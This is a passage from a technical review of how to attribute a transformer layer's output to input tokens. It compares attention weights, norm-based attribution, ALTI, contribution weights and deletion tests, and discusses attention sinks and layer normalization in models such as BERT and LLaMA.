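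Cancellation also matters when an analyst pools heads. Kobayashi and colleagues add a token's vectors over all heads in a layer and then take the length of the sum. If two heads write (1, 0) and (−1, 0) from the same token, the result is 0, whereas adding the two lengths would give 2. Their method is right for measuring what the layer as a whole receives from the token, but it hides that two heads used it. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) uses this method and adapts it to grouped-query attention, a common design in which several heads share one set of value vectors.

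A simpler measure, value-weighted attention, uses the length of the value vector before the output matrix is applied. In *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, Bricken and Pehlevan (2021) found that many value vectors in GPT-2 received very little attention but were long enough to dominate the sum. They warned against interpreting attention weights unless all value vectors have the same length. They also trained a GPT-2 model with value vectors of length one, and it performed as well as a standard one. Value-weighted attention is identical to the attention weights in such a model. Norm-based attribution could still differ from them, since the output matrix can stretch some vectors more than others, and the vectors could still point in opposite directions.

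### Separators and frequent words in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues applied their measure to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages averaging 122 tokens. In a typical head, the lengths of the projected value vectors had a standard deviation of 22% of the mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Most of this variation came from the heads' own matrices. The vectors entering a layer varied less in length, with a standard deviation of 12% of the mean, probably because layer normalization had just rescaled them.

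Each passage began with a special marker token and had a separator token after each of its two paragraphs. Clark and colleagues had earlier found that BERT gives very large attention weights to these tokens and to periods and commas, but that changing the weights on separators made little difference to its predictions. They suggested that a head attends to a separator when it has no useful information to add, but it was unclear how a head could give a token a large weight and still add nothing.

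The lengths supply the missing step. Kobayashi and colleagues computed the rank correlation between a token's attention weight and the length of its projected value vector:

| Token type | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Separators | −0.69 |
| Opening marker | −0.34 |
| Periods and commas | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

Separators have short value vectors where they receive large attention weights, so the two largely cancel. Under norm-based attribution, special tokens and punctuation generally contributed little to what BERT gathers from its input, the opposite of what attention weights alone suggest. A short vector could still have a large effect on later layers, but Clark and colleagues' intervention on the weights supports the same conclusion, so the evidence doesn't rest only on the choice of measure.

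Kobayashi and colleagues then compared both factors with word frequency. They ranked words from most to least common and found a correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector, but only 0.06 between its rank and its attention weight. They concluded that BERT plays down common words through length and not through weight, which is mostly right. But when they left out special tokens, periods and commas, the correlations were 0.69 for length and 0.28 for weight, so the weights also favor rarer words somewhat. Separators and punctuation marks had hidden this because they are very common but receive a lot of attention.

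Rare words tend to have longer vectors even at the model's input, before the attention step, according to work by Oyama and colleagues cited in *NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2024). *NormXLogit* tests ranking words by that length alone, which ignores context. In a sentiment classifier based on LLaMA 2, deleting the top-ranked words lowered the probability of the predicted class by an average of 0.299, compared with 0.256 for words chosen at random. In a task that matches questions to sentences, the drop was 0.272, less than the 0.284 for random words. Length can therefore be a clue to importance when rare words carry the answer, but a long vector doesn't by itself make a word important to a prediction.

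### Word alignment in translation

Translation allows a rough check on attributions, because human annotators can mark which source word corresponds to each translated word. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer five times from different random starting points. They paired each English word with the German word that had the highest attention weight, and separately with the one that had the longest weighted vector. They scored the pairs by alignment error rate, which is 0 when the pairs match the annotators' and rises toward 100 as they diverge.

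A row of the matrix can stand for either of two English words, since at each step the model has just read one word and is about to produce the next. Kobayashi and colleagues tried both:

| English word for the row | Layers | Attention weights | Norm-based attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word about to be produced | Average | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| The word about to be produced | Best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 |
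| The word just read | Average | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| The word just read | Best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 |

Two programs built for word alignment had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0. Norm-based attribution beat attention weights in every row, mainly because the end-of-sentence token had large weights but short vectors. It also did better in models with eight heads instead of four, with 26.3 against 38.7 for the best layer and the word just read. But pairing the attention weights with the word just read lowered the best layer's error by 17.9 points, while switching to norm-based attribution lowered it by only 6.3. Much of the apparent noise in the attention weights came from pairing them with the wrong English word.

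Picking the best layer requires the annotators' answers. Kobayashi and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't, which was to pick the layer with the longest weighted vectors. This gave 25.0 for the word just read and 83.0 for the word about to be produced, so the method chose a good layer in the first setting but a very poor one in the second.

*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego et al., 2022) extended the comparison for the word about to be produced. In the fifth layer, the error was 41.4 for norm-based attribution, 42.5 when the lengths also included the residual connection and layer normalization, and 38.8 for a measure based on distance from the output. The last difference is modest, since each figure varied by more than a point between training runs.

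All these figures measure plausibility, but a translation model need not use the source word that an annotator would choose. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, found that attention weights systematically misaligned words by favoring uninformative source tokens. They also found that the model used these tokens to control how much a prediction depended on the source sentence and how much on the translation so far. When a head puts most of its weight on a token with a short value vector, it adds little from the source, and the residual connection passes on the information from the existing translation almost unchanged.

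Norm-based attribution correctly shows that little content came from the end-of-sentence token. The attention weight shows that the head put its weight there instead of on the other source words, which partly explains why the source mattered so little at that step.

### Distance from the output

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, gave two reasons for not relying on length. First, the vectors that leave an attention step tend to point in similar directions, while the token vectors that make them up are much more spread out, especially in early layers. Two token vectors of equal length can therefore affect the output very differently. Second, a few coordinates have disproportionately large values in these models, and ordinary length gives them even more influence because it squares every coordinate.

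Their score, called ALTI, measures how close a token's vector comes to the output. It uses Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. With $y_i$ for the output and $t_{ij}$ for token j's part of it, the score is:

$$d_{ij} = \|y_i - t_{ij}\|_1, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - d_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - d_{ik})}$$

In the original method, $y_i$ and $t_{ij}$ also cover the residual connection and layer normalization, which the four-token example leaves out.

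Closeness to the output has a natural interpretation as the effect of removing a token. The difference $y_i - t_{ij}$ is what remains of the output without token j. The numerator is therefore the amount by which removing token j shortens the output, or zero if removing it lengthens the output. In the example, the output has a Manhattan length of 1. Removing B leaves nothing, so B's numerator is 1. Removing A leaves (1.3, 0), removing C leaves (0.7, −1.2), and removing D leaves (1, 1.2), with Manhattan lengths of 1.3, 1.9 and 2.2. These are all longer than the original output, so A, C and D get zero and B gets all the credit.

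Clipping at zero groups together tokens with different roles. A opposes the output, C supports it but also writes a lot in another direction, and D writes only in that other direction. Cunningham and Cirone object that distances can't distinguish tokens that reinforce the output from tokens that oppose it. Their version of the formula omits ALTI's attention weight, but the objection is partly right even for the correct formula. A's vector, (−0.3, 0), and a purely sideways vector, (0, 0.3), are both 1.3 from the output. A supporting vector of the same length, (0.3, 0), is closer, at 0.7, so distance does contain some information about sign.

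They also object that distances have no natural total. ALTI's scores sum to one only because they are divided by their total, which has no clear meaning and can even be zero. For example, if two tokens contribute (0.5, 3) and (0.5, −3), removing either one makes the output vector longer, so both scores are clipped to zero. This is probably rare, because the residual connection usually gives a position's own token a large part of the output.

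In removal tests, ALTI clearly beat lengths. Ferrando and colleagues used BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, on three sentiment datasets and a test of subject-verb agreement. They combined the matrices of all layers by multiplication, deleted the top-ranked words and recorded the average drop in the probability of the predicted class. To isolate the effect of direction, they used ordinary Euclidean distance for this comparison. The results for BERT were:

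| Dataset | Lengths | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.134 | 0.300 |
| Full film reviews | 0.148 | 0.286 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.082 | 0.212 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.273 | 0.374 |

Distance also performed best on every dataset in the other two models, and again when the researchers deleted all but the top-ranked words. Switching from Euclidean to Manhattan distance usually improved the results further, though by less. For RoBERTa on full film reviews, for example, the drop grew from 0.203 to 0.266.

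Some of ALTI's advantage may come from clipping rather than direction. The distance scores were clipped at zero, but the lengths were not. Multiplying a dozen matrices with only positive entries tends to spread attribution over many tokens, and the zeros produced by clipping counteract this. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from the effect of direction.

### Contribution weights

Cunningham and Cirone instead project each weighted vector onto the output. A token's contribution weight is

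$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\ \alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij}\cdot\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\cdot\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j),$$

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. The second form splits the score into the attention weight, the vector's length relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between the two. The cosine is 1 for a vector that points the same way as the output, 0 for one at a right angle and −1 for one that points the opposite way. Attention weights use the first factor, and norm-based attribution in effect uses the first two.

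In the example, the output has length 1 and lies along the first axis, so each contribution weight is just the first coordinate of the weighted vector:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Relative length | 0.60 | 4.00 | 8.25 | 12.00 |
| Cosine | −1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Contribution weight | −0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The order is B, C, D, A if signs count. If only size counts, B is first, A and C tie, and D is last.

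The projection drops the part of each token's vector that is at a right angle to the output, and these parts always cancel out across the row. The remaining shares always sum to one, but individual shares become unstable when a head's vectors nearly cancel. For example, three tokens with one-dimensional values of 1, 0 and −1 and attention weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 produce an output of only 0.1, so their contribution weights are 3, 0 and −2. Normalizing over a whole layer divides by the layer's output instead, so a single head with a tiny output doesn't cause this problem.

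In LLaMA-3.1-8B, attention weight, relative length and cosine vary fairly independently. The cosine averages about 0.01, so projected value vectors are spread roughly evenly between supporting and opposing the output. On a logarithmic scale, the attention weight has a correlation of −0.29 with relative length and 0.15 with the size of the cosine, so it only weakly predicts whether a token's vector is long or well aligned.

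Cunningham and Cirone measured how much of the variation in contribution weights each factor, or product of factors, could explain in the same model. They fitted a simple linear model to millions of sampled entries from web text and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For tokens other than the first in a text, the proportions were:

| Predictor | Web text | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
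| Attention weight | 0.449 | 0.455 |
| Relative length | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cosine | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Weight × length | 0.579 | 0.587 |
| Weight × cosine | 0.834 | 0.863 |
| Length × cosine | 0.021 | 0.026 |

Attention weight is the best single predictor but explains less than half of the variation. Adding alignment improves the prediction far more than adding length, except when the sample includes first tokens, where length helps more (0.305 with alignment and 0.489 with length on web text). Alignment also concentrates the scores on fewer tokens. The entropy of a row is lower when a few tokens dominate, and without the first token it averaged 2.61 for attention weights, 2.58 when lengths were included and 2.27 for contribution weights.

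A contribution weight is by definition the product of the three factors, so the regressions show where differences in this measure come from. They can't show that the measure tracks what influences the model. If the target were norm-based attribution instead, cosine would explain nothing beyond the other two factors. The case for counting direction therefore has to rest on interventions.

### Removing tokens from four models

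Cunningham and Cirone ran such interventions on Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They compared four measures:

- attention weights;
- attention weight times the length of the projected value vector, which they call value-weighted attention but which is norm-based attribution in the terms used here;
- the same score divided by the length of the layer's output;
- the absolute value of the contribution weight, in the version that sums to one over a layer.

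They averaged each token's scores within each head over all positions from the token's own onward. They then set the projected value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero, layer by layer, and recorded the change in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Removing important tokens should raise perplexity sharply, while removing the lowest-ranked tokens should barely change it. They did not remove attention sinks, because deleting one can ruin a model's predictions regardless of what the text is about.

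On the mathematics problems, contribution weights did best in both tests for every model and removal rate. Attention weights generally did worst. Adding the value vectors' lengths helped, and adding their direction helped most. The order was much the same on web text, apart from some irregular results for attention weights in DeepSeek-7B. The researchers also removed low-ranked tokens in LLaMA-3.1-8B during question-answering and language-understanding tests, and they could remove more tokens before accuracy fell when they ranked them by contribution weights. The advantage was smaller and less consistent when they ranked tokens across the whole model instead of within each layer.

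Dividing by the length of the layer's output brought only a slight gain. Cunningham and Cirone take the gain as a sign that a head's influence relative to the rest of the layer matters. But the divisor is the same for every token and head at a given position, so it can't change their order there. It changes only how much each position counts in the average, just as normalizing rows before adding them up does.

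Norm-based attribution probably lost partly because the researchers removed many tokens at once. They set vectors to zero without rescaling the remaining weights, so the length of a token's weighted vector is exactly how far the head's output moves when only that token is removed. In the four-token example, the top two tokens by length are C and D. Removing either one moves the output by at least 1.2, but removing both moves it by only 0.3, because they had been canceling each other. The top two by contribution weight are B and C, and removing both moves the output by 1.77. Components along the output's direction add up when the tokens have the same sign, while sideways components can cancel within the removed group. A measure that ignores sideways components therefore has an advantage when many tokens are removed, but may not have one when a single token is removed.

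Because the tests use absolute values, they show only that tokens with contribution weights far from zero matter more than tokens with weights near zero. They don't test the signed order, which puts A last in the example even though A ties with C by absolute value. A reader who wants to know which tokens shaped the output should probably not treat a token with a large negative weight as the least important in the row.

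### What each ranking answers

The example now has several rankings, all arithmetically correct. The removal procedure that Serrano and Smith used, which rescales the remaining weights to sum to one, produces another. Removing A doubles the weights of the other three tokens and moves the output from (1, 0) to (2.6, 0), a shift of 1.6. The shifts for B, C and D are 1.0, 1.42 and 1.34. A ranks first again, and B ranks last even though it has the largest contribution weight.

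| Measure | Order | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | A, B, C, D | How did the head divide its weight? |
| Norm-based attribution | C, D, B, A | How far does the output move without this token, if the other weights stay fixed? |
| Contribution weight | B, C, D, A | How much does this token add along the output's final direction? |
| ALTI | B, then a three-way tie | How much shorter is the output without this token? |
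| Removal with rescaling | A, C, D, B | How far does the output move if the other tokens take over this token's weight? |

D shows most clearly why these questions need separate answers. Its contribution weight is zero, yet removing it without rescaling moves the output by 1.2, from (1, 0) to (1, 1.2), making it 56% longer and turning it by about 50 degrees. The weight is zero because D's vector is at a right angle to the final output. But that output already includes D's effect, and it has its direction partly because D canceled C.

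One way to avoid this problem is to delete tokens and measure the effect directly. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced Value Zeroing, which does this by setting one token's value vector to zero, keeping the queries and keys fixed, and recomputing the layer's output at position i. The score is one minus the cosine between the old and new outputs. Unlike the scores above, it covers the whole layer, including the feed-forward block. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) compares Value Zeroing with other methods.

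The cosine is yet another choice about what counts as a change. Applied to the bare head in the example, Value Zeroing gives D 0.36 and C 0.50, so D no longer gets zero. A does, because removing A makes the output longer without turning it. B gets no score, since removing it leaves a zero vector, which has no direction. (In a real layer, the residual connection would normally prevent this.)

Deleting tokens one at a time also has a weakness. Abbasi and colleagues give the example of a review that calls a film "mediocre, maybe even bad". Removing either word may leave the verdict unchanged because the other remains, so both can appear unimportant. C and D in the earlier example have the opposite problem, since each looks very important when removed alone, but removing both changes little.

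Every measure in the table also stops at the head's output, while the model's prediction depends on what later parts of the network do with that output. They need not read it along its own direction. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, therefore projected each token's vector onto a direction that corresponds to a possible next word. The model has one such vector, $u_w$, for every word w in its vocabulary, and it computes the word's logit, its score before softmax, as the dot product of $u_w$ with the final vector at the current position. Token j's direct contribution to the logit through one layer is

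$$\Delta_{w \leftarrow j} = \langle t_{ij},\ u_w\rangle.$$

If $u_w$ is (0, 1) for one word in the four-token example, A and B contribute nothing to its logit, C adds 1.2 and D subtracts 1.2. For a word with the vector (1, 1), A, B, C and D contribute −0.3, 1.0, 1.5 and −1.2 respectively. C adds the most to both logits, although B has the largest contribution weight. D has a contribution weight of zero but lowers both logits by 1.2.

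Ferrando and colleagues used the difference between two words' vectors to study why a model preferred one word to the other. When GPT-2 chose "has" over "have" in one example, their method traced the choice to the subject, "report", which gradient and deletion methods failed to single out. Across several tests of grammar and of identifying who received an object, it ranked the words that should determine the choice higher than the other methods did. The researchers left out some sentences in which a word like "many", and not only the noun, could determine the verb form, which makes the expected answers more trustworthy. But they still had to assume that the models relied on the words a linguist would point to.

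Projecting a vector onto a word's direction measures only what the vector adds directly to that word's logit. D's large second coordinate could also affect where a later attention head attends, or a feed-forward block could transform it. A token that adds nothing to any word's logit at its own layer can therefore still change the prediction.

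## The first token, where the measures disagree most

In most language models, the first token of a text receives far more attention weight than the others, whatever it is. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) named such tokens attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and similar models the first token often has the largest attention weight in 98% of heads. That token is usually a start token, which the software places before every text and which carries no information about the text. Ranking tokens by attention weight therefore tends to put the least informative one at the top.

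### Why rows that sum to one produce a sink

Because attention weights sum to one, a head's output is a weighted average of projected value vectors. When nothing in the text is relevant to a head, its output should be zero, but softmax can't set every weight to zero. The output can be close to zero only if the weighted vectors cancel, or if nearly all the weight goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero. The vectors would have to cancel separately for every text, while a token with a near-zero value vector works for any text.

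*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that one-layer softmax models need a sink to do a particular task accurately. Each input has a start token, a trigger at a random position, and other tokens with random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the start token. Everywhere else it must output zero. Any such model that is accurate enough must, on almost all inputs, put nearly all its attention weight on the start token at every position except the trigger.

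The proof works by contradiction. If an ordinary token keeps a fixed share of the weight at a position where the output must be zero, its value vector must be close to zero. But the model uses the same value vector at the trigger, where tokens with different content must produce different averages, and vectors near zero can't do that. Only the start token can have a zero value vector without causing errors, because the average leaves it out.

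ReLU attention replaces softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero, so a row can be all zeros. Ran-Milo constructed a one-layer ReLU model that solves the task perfectly without a sink, and trained models of both kinds on sequences of 16 tokens. Over 1,000 test inputs, the softmax model put almost all its weight on the start token at every position except the trigger, while the ReLU model put almost none there and was about as accurate. For deeper softmax models, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position, and one head in a trained four-layer model had none.

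The task is artificial, but some heads in real models behave similarly. Ran-Milo cites one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token, and one in Llama 2-7B that is active on code but attends to the first token on encyclopedia text.

An analyst can also impose the sum-to-one rule on a model that doesn't have it. With ReLU attention, a row of zeros correctly shows that the head took nothing from any token, but the row can't be normalized because its total is zero. If the row instead contains a few tiny weights, dividing by their total makes a nearly inactive head look as active as one with large weights.

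None of this explains why the sink is usually the first token. Xiao and colleagues point out that every later position can attend to it. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, add that the first token can attend only to itself, so attention never mixes its value vector with others. To test whether this matters, they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself in every layer. The share of heads in which that token's average attention weight exceeded 0.3 rose from 0.1% to 74% in Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B.

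### The first token's score under three measures

Cunningham and Cirone averaged the first token's score over layers and positions in web text:

| Measure | LLaMA-1B | LLaMA-3B | LLaMA-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.632 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| Norm-based attribution | 0.147 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| Contribution weight | 0.243 | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In LLaMA-8B, the first token receives 71% of the attention weight but supplies only 14% of the output along the output's own direction. Cunningham and Cirone write that counting length lowers the first token's share in every model, and that counting direction lowers it further. The second claim is false for the 1B model, where counting direction raises the share from 0.147 to 0.243. The 3B and 8B models have shares identical to three decimals but different entropies, so one set of shares is probably a copying error. Attention weights give the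 first token a larger share than the other measures do in every model, but the evidence that counting direction lowers the share further may come from a single model.

The measures also differ in how they are normalized. Attention weights and contribution weights are shares of a total. Norm-based scores are weights times lengths, and the formula for their average doesn't divide them by any total. If 0.159 was computed with that formula, it is a length rather than a share. Doubling every value vector would double it, so comparing it with 0.142 would mean little.

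The first token's average share of 0.142 is not especially small either. If every row were split evenly in a 512-token text, its average would be only 0.013. The shares are also signed, so large positive ones in some heads may cancel large negative ones in others when averaged.

For tokens after the first, attention weight was the best single predictor of contribution weight. For the first token in LLaMA-3.1-8B, attention weight explains only 0.079 of the variation on web text, while cosine alone explains 0.518 and length times cosine explains 0.725. Cunningham and Cirone conclude that the first token's contribution is independent of its attention weight. A simpler explanation is that this token's attention weight is high in most heads, so it varies too little to explain much of the variation in contribution weight.

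The first token also determines how concentrated attention appears. Suppose a row gives 0.7 to the first token and 0.03 to each of ten others. Its entropy is 1.30, but it rises to 2.30 if the analyst drops the first token and rescales the rest to sum to one. LLaMA-8B shows a similar jump:

| Measure | Entropy with the first token | Entropy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 1.21 | 2.61 |
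| Norm-based attribution | 2.30 | 2.58 |
| Contribution weight | 1.79 | 2.27 |

An entropy of 1.21 corresponds to an even split among about 3 tokens, and 2.61 to an even split among about 14. Attention weights are the most concentrated of the three measures when the first token is included and the least concentrated when it is excluded. The two smaller models show the same reversal, so any claim about which measure is more selective depends on whether the analyst includes the first token.

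### Idle store, switch or opponent

Xiao and colleagues describe the sink as a place where excess attention goes. The short value vectors support this, much as they did for BERT's separators. On this view, an analyst can delete the weight on the sink without losing anything.

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, argue that the weight works as a switch. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is

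$$o_i \approx (1-\alpha_{i1})\sum_{j>1}\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-\alpha_{i1}}\,\tilde v_j.$$

The sum is what the head would output if the first token were absent, and the factor in front scales it down. With a sink weight of 0.95, only 5% of that output remains. The weight therefore describes the head rather than the first token.

Dropping the first token and rescaling each row can make a token with a small weight look more important than one with a much larger weight. Suppose the first token has a weight of 0.95 at one position and token X has 0.04. At another position, the first token has 0.10 and token Y has 0.45. After rescaling, X has 0.8 and Y has 0.5, even though X's original weight was less than a tenth of Y's. Dropping the first token without rescaling the other weights avoids this.

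Some newer models have a separate way to switch off an attention head. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, adds a learned number to the softmax denominator, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than one. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next multiplies attention outputs by a learned gate. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) cites earlier work in which such a gate reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. A heat map of a gated model's attention weights looks cleaner, but it leaves out the gate, so a head that is switched off can still appear active.

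Cunningham and Cirone argue that the sink actively counteracts other tokens. They found that the projected value vectors of other tokens have cosines of about 0.2 with one another, but about −0.2 with the sink's. Many small attention weights on ordinary tokens would therefore add up to a drift in a shared direction, which the sink's vector would counteract. When they shrank the sink's value vector toward zero in layers 2 to 30 of LLaMA-8B, perplexity rose steadily, which is hard to explain if the sink only holds unused attention.

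But shrinking the vector also removes the part at a right angle to the shared direction, so the test doesn't show that opposition is what matters. Cunningham and Cirone also found that a head's output is shortest when the sink's weight is somewhat below one. They again attribute this to opposition, though a sink vector at a right angle to the others would have the same effect. For example, if the other tokens average to (1, 0) and the sink's vector is (0, 0.5), the output has length 0.5 when the sink has all the weight and 0.45 when it has 0.8.

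The sink may instead supply a constant that the model has learned to rely on. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2024) found that a few coordinates of the vectors at sink tokens are thousands of times larger than typical ones. Setting four of them to zero in an early layer of LLaMA2-7B lowered average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their average over many texts left it at 68.94%. The model's accuracy depends on these values, but they carry almost no information about the particular text. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) similarly describes the sink's value vector as a bias added at every position. A constant that happens to point away from the other tokens would also fit Cunningham and Cirone's results.

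Different sinks may also do different things. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds in the same image model. In the early and middle layers, sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual and worked as off switches. In deeper layers, sinks had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector at every position. The two kinds look alike in a map of attention weights.

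### Why deleting a sink breaks the model

Deleting a sink can ruin a model, even though the token contributes so little. When Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a long book and kept only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, perplexity reached 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model needed some tokens at the start of the text, but their content made little difference.

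Much of the puzzle comes from treating two kinds of deletion as one. Dropping a token from memory removes both its key and its value, so softmax redistributes its weight among the remaining tokens. If the dropped token is a sink with a weight of 0.95, every other weight becomes 20 times larger, and a head that was nearly off writes at full strength. Contribution weights don't capture this effect because they are calculated with the attention weights held fixed. Setting only the value vector to zero leaves the other attention weights in that layer unchanged, so the head stays nearly off.

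Fesser and colleagues tested this distinction in image models. For sinks that work as off switches, setting the value vector to zero changed little, while removing the attention to them was much more disruptive. Fu and colleagues set the first token's stored value vector to zero in language models. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Where they zeroed the value vector | Average of nine tests | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
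|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 70.36 | 75.42 | 87.64 |
| Heads with an average sink weight above 0.75 | 70.38 | 75.46 | 87.87 |
| All heads | 64.10 | 50.27 | 87.57 |

The second row supports the switch reading. In the third row, the model lost a third of its MMLU score, though Fu and colleagues call this loss negligible too. The larger Qwen3-14B's score fell much less, from 79.05 to 74.67. The first token's value vector evidently can matter in heads where that token isn't a strong sink.

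Redistributed weight doesn't explain everything. In one version of their removal tests, Cunningham and Cirone let sinks be among the tokens whose value vectors they set to zero, a procedure that doesn't redistribute any weight within a layer. Removing the top tokens by attention weight still made the models collapse immediately. Removing the top tokens by contribution weight, which ranked the sinks lower, led to a more gradual decline.

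This may be because they zeroed vectors in every layer, including the early ones where the sink forms. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) traces the sink to a circuit in which the first token attends only to itself and feed-forward blocks greatly amplify the resulting vector. Zeroing the first token's value vector in the early layers may keep it from becoming a sink, which would activate heads throughout the later layers.

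A token with a low contribution weight may therefore still be unsafe to delete. Qwen3-8B has several sinks, and most of the measures Cunningham and Cirone tested ranked some of them as unimportant, so removing the lowest-ranked tokens damaged the model early. Attention weights identify such tokens better because they show where a head places its attention to keep its output small.

But a token can be vital to the model without explaining a particular answer. The line breaks and averaged coordinates show that the model needs the sink to be present, but that the sink's content makes little difference. Someone who wants to know why a model gave one answer rather than another should therefore compare the sink with a typical sink instead of with no sink, and in that comparison its influence is close to zero.

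Dropping the first column automatically would be a mistake, though. Kiya and colleagues found that, in texts without a start token, the first token was a sink in 93% of heads in Llama-2-7B but only 3% in Mistral-7B, where dropping it would usually discard an ordinary word. Fu and colleagues note that punctuation marks can also attract a lot of attention while carrying content gathered from earlier tokens. They suggest identifying idle sinks by high attention weight combined with a short value vector. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes sinks with long value vectors, which can dominate a head's output at many positions.

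## Exact linear reconstructions and what they hold fixed

Most of the measures so far stop at the attention step. An exact linear reconstruction also covers the residual connection, layer normalization and the feed-forward block. It breaks the output at a position into one vector per token, and the vectors add up exactly to the output. This exactness doesn't settle which measure to trust, because the vectors can add up to the output and still divide the credit among the tokens wrongly. Every reconstruction of this kind also treats some quantities as constants, although they depend on the tokens too.

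### The attention block

The attention step is already a sum with one vector per token. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi et al., 2021) extended this sum to the rest of the attention block. In the output for token i, the vector that the residual connection adds counts toward token i's own share.

Layer normalization is harder because it isn't linear. It takes a vector $y$, subtracts the mean of its coordinates, $m(y)$, and divides by their standard deviation, $s(y)$. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor in $\gamma$ and adds a learned bias $\beta$. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the subtraction splits neatly among tokens, but the standard deviation doesn't. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore compute $s(y)$ once, from the whole vector, and use it for every token's part $y_j$:

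$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_j \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. The equation is exact because $s(y)$ is the number the model really divided by.

Suppose two tokens contribute (3, 0) and (1, 2), and ignore $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The total is (4, 2), with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, so the output is (1, −1). The tokens' shares are (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which suggests that the second token opposes the output. But without the second token, the total would be (3, 0), the standard deviation would be 1.5, and the output would still be (1, −1). The share describes what the token adds if the standard deviation stays at 1, but removing the token changes the standard deviation. The example is extreme because layer normalization of two coordinates always gives (1, −1) or (−1, 1), unless the coordinates are equal. In a real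 model, removing one token among many probably changes the standard deviation much less.

### How much a position mixes with others

Kobayashi and colleagues used their reconstruction to measure how much of a position's new vector comes from other positions. Their mixing ratio takes the length of everything that comes from other positions and divides it by that length plus the length of what comes from the position itself. The averages depend heavily on which parts of the block the ratio includes:

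| What the ratio includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weighted, projected value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, assuming the residual connection supplies half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weighted, projected value vectors and the real residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| All of the above vectors, after layer normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

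The models and texts are the same in every row. From attention weights alone, a reader would conclude that nearly everything at a position comes from other positions, while the last row suggests that about four fifths of it was already there. These results differ mainly because the residual connection carries much longer vectors than the attention heads write. This helps explain why earlier researchers could discard a model's learned attention patterns with little harm.

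In BERT-base, the ratio ranges from 1.3% to 61.3% across positions. In its middle and later layers, BERT mixes relatively more at masked positions, where it has to fill in a missing word. Models with fewer layers also mix more, averaging 37% in the smallest BERT model and 15% in the largest.

Context can matter even when the ratio is low. Earlier layers have already mixed context into the vector at each position. Vectors from different tokens can also cancel, which lowers the ratio. A part that makes up a fifth of the length can still determine a prediction if the rest varies little with context.

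### Why one layer normalization was worse than two

*GlobEnc* adds BERT's second layer normalization to the calculation but skips the feed-forward block that comes before it. To test each addition, the paper combines the matrices of all layers by multiplication and correlates the resulting token ranking with a gradient-based one, where 1 means identical order:

| Measure | Sentiment | Sentence implication | Hate speech |
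|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Lengths of weighted vectors | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Lengths with residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
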